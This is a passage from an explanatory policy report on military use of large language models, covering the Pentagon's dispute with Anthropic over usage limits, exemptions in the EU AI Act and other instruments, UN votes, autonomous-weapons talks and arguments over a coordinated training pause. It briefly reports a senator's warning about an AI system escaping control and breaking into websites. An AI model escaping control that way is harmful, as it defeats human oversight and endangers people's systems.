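A Secretary can also rewrite the directive without anyone else's approval. Since the defence act for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the text. The act for fiscal 2025 also requires regular reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. These reporting requirements don't forbid any weapon. In March 2026, soon after the designations, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon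 from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, for launching nuclear weapons, or for killing without human authorisation. The first and last bans resemble Anthropic's limits, but a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

Vacancies at the Pentagon's responsible-AI office weaken the government's claim that its internal rules make a supplier's limits unnecessary, because someone has to check that the Pentagon follows those rules. The Government Accountability Office reported the vacancies in October 2026. In February, the office had filled three of its ten posts, for a department of three million people. The D.C. Circuit left it to the Secretary to balance the risks, and the office is meant to help him do so.

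### What company policy can still do

A developer's policy restrains a military only while the military agrees to it. When the Pentagon stopped agreeing to Anthropic's limits, it took only seven weeks, from Hegseth's memo to the OpenAI agreement, to replace them with OpenAI's weaker ones, at least on paper. Replacing the model took longer, and the delay gave Anthropic more leverage than its contract did. That leverage will shrink as the Pentagon adds suppliers, which it is doing partly for that reason.

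Competition makes it harder for a developer to hold out. If one company refuses a use it thinks dangerous and a rival accepts, the use goes ahead and the first company loses the revenue. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, so at least some people at the rival companies disliked this result. OpenAI and Google could have insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic but didn't, though an agreement among competitors on which sales to refuse might have raised antitrust problems.

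The dispute still had some effect. OpenAI's terms address surveillance and autonomous weapons, and they probably wouldn't have done so as prominently if Anthropic had quietly signed. Anthropic also survived its exclusion. Its valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion afterward, which the D.C. Circuit cited in doubting that the label had done the company much harm. A company with enough other customers can survive refusing the Pentagon, but a start-up that depends on military contracts probably can't.

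The ruling could also affect safety rules that governments impose. If a state law required developers to make their models refuse certain cyber tasks, the Pentagon could apparently exclude a company for obeying it, because on the majority's reading a developer's reason for building in a refusal is irrelevant. The court did not consider such a case. A federal statute could avoid the problem by specifying which restrictions suppliers must include and barring agencies from penalising suppliers for including them.

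Such a statute would also prevent the Pentagon from avoiding a limit by switching to a competing supplier, because every supplier would have to observe it. But Congress would have to impose the limit on the armed forces as well as on the companies, and AI laws usually exempt the armed forces.

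## Which laws and international agreements cover military use?

The general AI laws exempt armed forces, but the exemptions are worded differently, and the wording determines whether a developer with both military and civilian customers still has to comply. Separate rules and commitments cover military AI, but most are voluntary. The talks that could produce a new treaty are about autonomous weapons, while armed forces use large language models mainly for other purposes.

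### The EU AI Act and the word "exclusively"

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, is the most detailed general law on AI. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any organisation, so it covers a contractor that runs a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself. It also applies to systems used "with or without modification", so the Act does not cover an army's use of an ordinary office product for defence.

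The EU AI Act's exemption for exclusively military systems does not cover a company that also sells its LLMs to civilians. Mistral, for example, supplies the French armed forces but also sells its models to ordinary businesses, so it has to meet the Act's requirements for providers. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act, and its provider must comply. The army's own use of the models remains exempt.

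Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also test it against deliberate misuse, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An army that buys such a model benefits from this testing. The duty to report incidents helps it much less, because the developer can't see mistakes made on a closed military network and so can't report them.

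A developer could also tune a version of its model for armed forces and sell it only to them. That version would pass the "exclusively" test and fall outside the Act, but the base model would stay covered as long as civilians could buy it. A model that a defence ministry trained from scratch for its own forces would have no civilian sales to bring it under the Act. The text is slightly unclear here, because Article 2(3) exempts AI "systems" and the Act treats general-purpose "models" separately. But the same article protects member states' powers over national security in general terms, so a regulator would have little chance of inspecting such a model.

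If police borrow a military system, the EU's AI Act applies to their use of it, since law enforcement is not an exempt purpose. But law enforcement and national security are often hard to separate in counter-terrorism, and a government that wants to avoid the Act has a reason to call its purpose national security. In *Privacy International* (2020), a case about British telecoms companies that had to hand over customers' data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't take a measure out of EU law merely by saying that it serves national security. The Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, which looks like an attempt to stop the court from applying EU law to AI companies as it did to telecoms companies, though the court will decide whether that works.

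### "Related to" is much broader

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 completely excludes matters "relating to national defence". It also lets a state choose whether to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", such as the work of its intelligence services, but in those activities the state must still respect international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions.

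The Council of Europe's exemption for activities "related to" national security is far broader than the EU's, which uses the words "exclusively for". A laboratory that trains a frontier model for both the public and an army is doing something related to national security, even if nearly all its customers are civilians. The laboratory remains bound under the EU's wording, but its government could plausibly argue that the training run is exempt under the Council of Europe's.

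Anyone drafting a coordinated pause would have to choose between wordings like these. An exemption for "exclusively" military training would cover only training runs reserved for the armed forces, so the pause would still bind OpenAI, Google and every other developer that sells to the public. An exemption for anything "related to" national security would let a government release its leading laboratory from the pause by giving it a defence contract, and the Pentagon has already given contracts to several laboratories.

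### The UN's panel and the White House accord

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. Both cover only non-military AI. This excludes military uses but not the models that militaries use. The panel can therefore study how often Gemini invents facts, even though the Pentagon uses it, but not how often this happens in intelligence reports, where a mistake could lead to deaths.

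Leaving out the military did not win American support. When the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The exemption may have helped persuade other countries to agree, but the United States evidently objected to UN involvement in AI more generally.

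On 25 November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian resolution on AI and development by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected, and that Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and expressly excludes military use, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Its co-authors included North Korea and Belarus. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented it as support for AI as a technology "for all". Four days before the vote, Russia had helped to prevent a commitment to binding rules on autonomous weapons. Excluding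 military use from a text lets a government call for international cooperation on AI while keeping its own armed forces out of it.

The main American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

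At least four of the six signatories have agreements with the Pentagon, so the accord covers most of the developers that matter for military use. But internal controls, auditors and board committees concern how a company runs itself, and they don't limit what a customer does with a model. An auditor who inspects a company's records can learn only what the company knows, so if the Pentagon runs a copy that its developer can't observe, the auditor would learn nothing about how officers use it.

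### Why governments want exemptions

Some of these exemptions follow from the limits governments set on each organisation's powers. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work. Neither organisation could have written rules for armies unless its member states had first agreed to change its powers.

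The limit on the UN bodies was the General Assembly's choice, since it could have asked its panel to study military use. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, has voted on military AI every year since 2024. One practical reason to keep the subjects apart is that governments that would never discuss their weapons with a panel of scientists may still discuss schools and hospitals.

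Secrecy is another reason. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must prepare technical files that regulators can inspect, and register the systems in a database. Files on every targeting system in Europe would be valuable to a foreign spy, and even a list of the systems would reveal something. This is a good argument against public registration, but a weaker one for a complete exemption, because the Act already has a partial solution for police and border agencies. They register their systems in a section of the database that the public can't see. A defence ministry could similarly report to an inspector with a security clearance.

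The broadest reason for exempting military use is sovereignty. Governments generally refuse to let outsiders decide how they defend themselves, and they have insisted on special treatment for armed forces in nuclear and climate agreements too. The EU AI Act's recital on the military exemption also says that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in military activities. That is reasonable only if international law has adequate rules for military AI.

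### The law of war already applies

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to every weapon and method of fighting, including those developed after it was written. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified this protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

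These duties fall on people and states, so a commander can't pass them to a model. An officer who approves a target from Claude's summary has the same duty to verify the target as one who read the original reports. At Minab, checking would probably have been feasible, given the satellite images and the reported database warnings. Lawyers can argue this without proving anything about AI.

The law of war is much better suited to judging a particular strike than to setting a standard for software. Whether a precaution is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, so nobody can use that term to derive a maximum error rate for a model or a minimum review time. To judge a strike, investigators also need evidence of what the officer saw, which the state that carried out the strike usually keeps secret.

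Article 36 of the same protocol comes closer to a rule for technology. It requires states to review whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. A missile clearly needs such a review and a program that formats travel forms doesn't, but lawyers disagree about programs that rank or summarise possible targets. Even a state that does review these programs can learn little about a new LLM from its review of the previous one. At the pace Hegseth wants, the Pentagon's lawyers would have to repeat the work every time a developer issued a new model.

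None of these rules restricts the development of more capable models. The law of war governs how people fight, so it doesn't cover training a model in peacetime. It also doesn't cover peacetime spying or office work, which make up much of what the Pentagon and intelligence agencies do with LLMs.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States proposed the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and opened a revised version for endorsement that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It covers military AI broadly, including decision-support systems. Endorsing states promise to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise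 to train the people who use these systems, partly to reduce automation bias.

These promises deal with the right problems. If the Pentagon had shown that it kept them all in Iran, it could have answered many of the questions about how officers reviewed Maven's targets. But the declaration has no inspectors or penalties, and a state can endorse it without publishing anything. The American government wrote the declaration, yet the Pentagon left its own responsible-AI office badly short of staff.

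The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) at about the same time. In The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China supported a modest call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, backed a longer "Blueprint for Action". According to Reuters, only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a set of 20 principles, and both the United States and China declined. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine.

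The summits' texts became more specific while the two countries whose companies build most of the models dropped out. The signatories still include important buyers of military AI, which could require their suppliers to follow the principles. But a British or Dutch purchasing rule would influence an American developer much less than the Pentagon's does. PressAfrik reports that the next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

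### How the General Assembly voted

Each autumn, the UN's First Committee votes on draft resolutions, which then go to a second vote in a plenary session, usually in December. All UN members can vote both times, but some delegations miss one of the votes, so the totals differ. People often compare a committee vote from one year with a plenary vote from another and mistake this difference for a change in opinion.

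| Subject of the resolution | Year | Stage | For–against–abstained, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 2024 | Committee | 165–2–6 |
| Military AI in general | 2025 | Committee | 166–5–5 |
| Military AI in general | 2025 | Plenary | 167–5 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 2025 | Committee | 115–8–44 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 2025 | Plenary | 118–9–44 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | Committee | 161–3–13 |
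| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | Committee | 156–5–8 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | Plenary | 164–6–7 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2026 | Committee | 163–5 |

The resolution on military AI in general is the most relevant to LLMs because it isn't limited to weapons. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia opposed it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that a year later the United States voted against a similar text, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. Klare gives 166 votes in favour and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* gives 163, but both give five against.

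The American delegation said the 2025 resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution only encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and set up three days of talks in 2026 for them to exchange views and consider next steps. The delegation was presumably more worried about what might follow, since many treaties began with talks of this kind.

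The resolution on nuclear weapons demanded that people keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. The United Nations lists nine countries that opposed it in plenary, including six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain, France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control, so their votes don't show that they want to let software launch missiles. The demand applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", wording that nuclear powers tend to resist whatever else a text contains. Still, the three voted against a version of their own promise that covered every country.

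Support for rules on autonomous weapons has been fairly steady. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports 161 votes in favour in that year's committee vote. The campaign reported 156 in favour in the 2025 committee vote, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records a plenary vote of 164 to 6 on 1 December 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate rules, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). That is seven more supporters than in the previous committee vote, which is the fair comparison, and for a more demanding text, though it is one fewer than in the previous plenary vote.

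General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, so a government can vote for one without changing anything. These vote counts are most useful for identifying the few opponents, which have included the United States and Russia every year since 2025.

### Talks in June and a new forum in October

Three days of talks on military AI took place in June 2026. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) describe recent UN discussions as adding a new forum on the global governance of military AI. The forum is the natural place at the UN to discuss LLMs that summarise intelligence or rank targets, because it is not limited to autonomous weapons. But its mandate was to exchange views, not to write rules.

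Governments discussed the subject again in the First Committee that October. According to PressAfrik, Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets and warned that doing so without human control is dangerous. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, also insisted on human control. The United States said the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence". Washington has been more willing to talk to China directly, and the two governments agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI.

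The United States still supports some UN work on AI. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body in Geneva, opened a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026, with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In October the centre's director, Robin Geiss, announced that it would host a forum for governments, companies, researchers and others to work on military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). He was vague about what the forum would do. The five countries may be willing to fund the centre because it can require so little of them.

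UNIDIR's plan for industry is more concrete. It is consulting defence companies, software developers and investors on voluntary guidelines for responsible behaviour. Geiss argues that companies' design and development decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate within the law. That is partly true of LLMs, since the Pentagon can't easily retrain Claude or Gemini. But reliability and legality also depend on how fast officers work and what records they can see, which developers don't control. A company that followed the guidelines would also need a customer who accepted them, and Anthropic lost its position as a Pentagon supplier over just two restrictions.

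### What the November 2026 conference agreed

The only UN-backed process that might soon produce a binding treaty on military AI concerns lethal autonomous weapons. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework with five protocols, each covering one type of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and states choose which protocols to join. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

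On 5 September 2026, after years of work, an expert group chaired by the Netherlands agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, welcomed the consensus among 128 states, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). American and Russian delegates had weakened the text by deleting or diluting provisions that most others supported, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he also cites a Washington Post investigation that described the same tactics.

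Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed moving to formal negotiations. Their plan gave negotiators 25 days in Geneva, over three sessions in 2027, and required a draft protocol by the end of that year. It contained no specific bans, leaving those to the negotiators.

The convention's review conference, held from 16 to 20 November, rejected the seven states' timetable and agreed that experts would "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. To "negotiate" a protocol would have implied that it was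 meant to be legally binding.

The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and Africanews reports that Israel did too. About 100 countries wanted regulation, fewer than the 163 that had voted for negotiations in New York a month earlier, partly because many UN members don't belong to the convention. The five opponents in New York were outvoted, but in Geneva one of them would have been enough to block an agreement.

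Before the conference, Løvold predicted that Washington and Moscow would seek a process with voluntary measures, a consensus rule and no firm deadline. They got the consensus rule and kept voluntary measures possible, but had to accept a two-year limit. The limit is weaker than it appears, because a state that dislikes the draft can wait out the two years and then refuse to adopt it.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, but admitted that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the law of war, regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users can't predict, and to restrict the rest. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life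 Institute, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that this was the 14th year of talks.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves, outside the convention. Other governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s, and both times produced a binding treaty within a couple of years. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind many armies but not the ones most able to build such weapons.

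### Why a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss most language models

The Maven Smart System doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person orders each strike, even if Claude's summary is poor or the person gives the order hastily. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 therefore doesn't cover the system, and a total ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't either.

The ban would also exclude nearly everything else governments are known to do with LLMs. It would probably not cover an agent that breaks into a foreign network either, because the Geneva talks concern weapons that use physical force.

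UN members know about this gap. In its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly called the wider discussion of military AI complementary, meaning a separate subject that should fit with the weapons talks. The separation has helped those talks, since 128 countries could hardly have agreed on a text that also covered chatbots used in military headquarters. But it has left the wider discussion as only an exchange of views, without the mandate and schedule that the weapons talks have.

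A treaty might make LLMs more important to armed forces. If the law required a person to approve each target, commanders who wanted speed would have a reason to buy software that helps that person decide faster. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target would satisfy a rule that required only human approval. A rule that also required the officer to have enough time and information to refuse would be much more useful, and it would cover decision support too. Campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" suggests such a rule, but the November mandate leaves its content to the experts.

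The law of war is the only binding instrument in the table below that applies to an army's use of an LLM to help choose targets, and it has no provisions specific to AI. None of the instruments limits the training of new models for military use.

| Instrument | Legally binding? | Covers armed forces? | Covers military decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No, but it binds developers that also sell to civilians | No |
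| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify it | No | No |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | No | No | No |
| White House accord (2026) | No | No; it concerns companies' own controls | No |
| Law of war | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the duties of the people who use it |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes, in states that endorse it | Yes |
| REAIM principles (2026) | No | Yes, in the 35 states that signed | Yes |
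| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | No | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| General Assembly resolution on nuclear command (2025) | No | Yes | Only in nuclear command systems |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | No | Yes | No |
| Conventional-weapons mandate (November 2026) | Undecided; experts will make a recommendation | Yes | Probably not |
| UNIDIR's industry guidelines (in preparation) | No | No; they are for companies | Possibly, through product design |

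## Why do governments cite military rivalry against a pause?

Since 2023, American officials have rejected a pause on the grounds that China or Russia would carry on and overtake the United States. This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a coordinated pause, which the best-known proposals have asked for.

### Two refusals, three years apart

In May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, told an intelligence conference that he knew some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months". His answer for both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies was "No". He thought a pause risked giving up leadership in AI to China or Russia, as Demarest reported in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023).

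The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said on 23 September 2026 that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in the United States. According to MeriTalk, Stanley accepted that AI carries risks but said that American companies were ahead and that the Pentagon wanted to harness their "commercial dominance".

Sherman rejected a pause before LLMs had spread through the Pentagon, and Stanley rejected one afterwards. The Pentagon's dependence on these models therefore can't be why it first opposed a pause, though that dependence may have hardened its opposition.

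Sherman was also rejecting a broader pause than the letter proposed, since the letter concerned training runs that only a few companies could attempt. Demarest cites a count of at least 685 Pentagon AI projects in early 2021, but that was well before ChatGPT, so a six-month halt to such training would have affected few of them, if any. By 2026 the same halt would have delayed models that the Pentagon was waiting for, which made Stanley's objection more relevant.

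Other officials agreed with Stanley. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that the United States must not lose the AI race, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that an AI system that escapes control and breaks into websites is as dangerous to the Pentagon as to anyone else.

The weak point in Stanley's remark is the word "unilateral". The 2023 letter called for a pause that was public, verifiable and binding on all key actors. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI, but he had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international agreement. Stanley's phrase describes the bill on its own, since Congress has little power over laboratories in China, but it doesn't describe the agreement.

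### What Trump and Xi have said

Trump argues that American restrictions on AI would benefit China. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. In the same remarks he called it "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

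Trump also said in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day in Washington, he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." These statements are compatible if Trump means guardrails on what AI systems do and not on how fast companies improve them, and he has left little room for a limit on that speed.

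Xi talks much more about safety. In September he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account of the meeting, which Stan summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (2026). In November he called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But neither statement proposes to slow AI development, so Xi hasn't offered Washington a pause.

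Each side also claims the other is behind. Trump says the United States leads and China is second. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. A government that believes its rival is behind will tend to see a proposed pause as the rival's attempt to buy time.

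### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to respond in kind, even if no state wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that how severe the dilemma is depends on two conditions.

The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If attack has the advantage, a state that waits may lose, so it has reason to arm early and even to strike first. A fortress can't invade anybody, so building one causes neighbours little alarm, but a tank can defend a border or cross it. The dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of arms look alike. When defence has the advantage and its weapons look different, states can protect themselves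 without frightening each other.

In cyber operations, a better model helps both attackers and defenders, so it is unclear which side it favours. Attackers probably gain most in the months after the model appears, because many organisations are slow to patch their software, and defenders may catch up later. In conventional war, software that prepares target lists quickly may favour the side that strikes first, because its opponent has not yet moved or hidden its forces.

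A general-purpose model is harder for a foreign observer to monitor than a tank. The observer can count tanks and see where they are, but can't tell what a model is used for by inspecting its weights or data centre, because that depends on what its users type.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But China cannot know that the United States would use such a lead only for defence.

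So at least for cyber operations, frontier models probably come close to Jervis's most dangerous case. This explains why neither government wants to stop alone. It also makes a mutual limit more valuable, since neither government can reassure the other by choosing purely defensive models.

The dilemma also assumes that both states mainly want to be safe. Stanley said that the United States should maintain its "dominance". A state that wants superiority for its own sake would give something up even if everyone kept to the pause.

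### How long could cheating stay hidden?

Game theory offers a simple model of when two rival states would keep to a pause. In each period, say three months, each state either keeps the agreement or cheats by training in secret. A state gets R per period if both keep the agreement, P if both race, and T if it cheats while the other complies, where T > R > P. Each state values a benefit next period at d times the same benefit now, where d is between 0 and 1.

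Suppose cheating stays hidden for k periods, after which the other state resumes training and both race for good. A state that complies gets R in every period, worth R/(1 − d) in total. A cheat gets T for k periods and P from then on, worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9 and T = 5, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, restraint survives if cheating stays hidden for six periods but not for seven. If T = 8, the right-hand side rises to 5/7, or about 0.71, and restraint survives only if cheating is hidden for no more than three periods. With three-month periods, raising the reward for cheating from 5 to 8 cuts the time inspectors have to detect it from 18 months to nine.

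| Case | T | R | P | d | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest hidden cheating that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain from cheating | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Large gain from cheating | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 3 periods |
| Less patient governments | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 3 periods |
| Racing is very dangerous | 5 | 3 | −5 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 15 periods |

The numbers are invented, but they help show where people disagree. Someone who thinks an open race could end in disaster would choose something like the last row, where even slow inspections are enough. They might also lower T, since secret training can go wrong too, and if T falls below R, nobody has a reason to cheat. A president who thinks AI is almost completely good would set P much closer to R, which makes the agreement harder to keep.

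The model omits the harm an honest state suffers while its rival cheats. Fear of that harm could lead a government to refuse a pause that neither side would in fact break. The model also assumes that inspectors always discover cheating after exactly k periods and never raise a false alarm. It treats each state as one patient decision-maker, although presidents leave office and companies lobby. It has only two players, so it can't include a third country that keeps training AI while the other two pause.

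The model's most serious omission is the possibility of a permanent lead. The model assumes that a state that cheats loses its advantage as soon as the other state starts racing again. If the advantage lasts, so that the cheating state gets W per period instead of falling back to P, and W is at least as large as R, cheating is always the better choice, however quickly the other state finds out.

### How much is a small lead worth?

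Trump's claim that "Whoever wins SI wins" depends on a lead lasting. The best argument that it would last is that AI models increasingly help to build their successors. If a better model speeds up research enough, a laboratory that is six months ahead could soon be two years ahead, and its government would share the benefit. Nobody knows whether that will happen. A limited supply of chips or the time experiments take could slow the leader down.

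The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained power from general-purpose technologies mostly by spreading them through their economies, and less by inventing them first. The Pentagon waited more than eight months for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, which somewhat supports this. A rival whose models were six months behind but reached its staff within two months would have had a comparable model in use by then. Open weights and distillation also help followers catch up.

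Even a short lead matters in cyber operations, but it matters less in some other uses. Officials who talk about a single race hide this difference.

People who make the race argument also overlook that a pause would help the leading country, which would stay ahead if both sides complied. Bessent says that China is probably many years behind in chips. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. If he is right, Beijing may have more reason than Washington to refuse a pause. China already rejects nuclear arms reduction talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and it could object to a pause on similar grounds.

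### Rivals have stopped before

The closest precedent for a pause is the halt in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958. It lasted almost three years, during one of the worst periods of the Cold War. The Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States tested underground two weeks later but was not ready to begin a new series of atmospheric tests until the following April.

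Opponents of a pause can fairly cite this as an example of a rival using a pause to prepare. But in 1963 the same three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, and they kept to the ban. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built a huge weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. The cheating stayed mostly hidden for around two decades. In the model, restraint survives such a long delay in detection only if governments are very patient, and few governments are that patient.

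These cases show that rivals do sometimes hold back, but they also suggest that a training pause would fail if it relied on trust. Stopping nuclear tests cost law firms and hospitals nothing, whereas a training pause would be expensive for civilian companies, which could be expected to join the armed forces in opposing it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think states could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

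Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival approaching AI dominance sabotages the rival's project. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and if those failed, it could attack power plants or data centres. Because each state expects this, neither tries for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already roughly in this position, since data centres are large, vulnerable and hard to hide. The idea is appealing because it doesn't require trust or a treaty.

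Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and the differences are large. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, based on an estimate of its rival's progress. The state will act too late if that estimate is too low, and may start a war over an ordinary product if it is too high.

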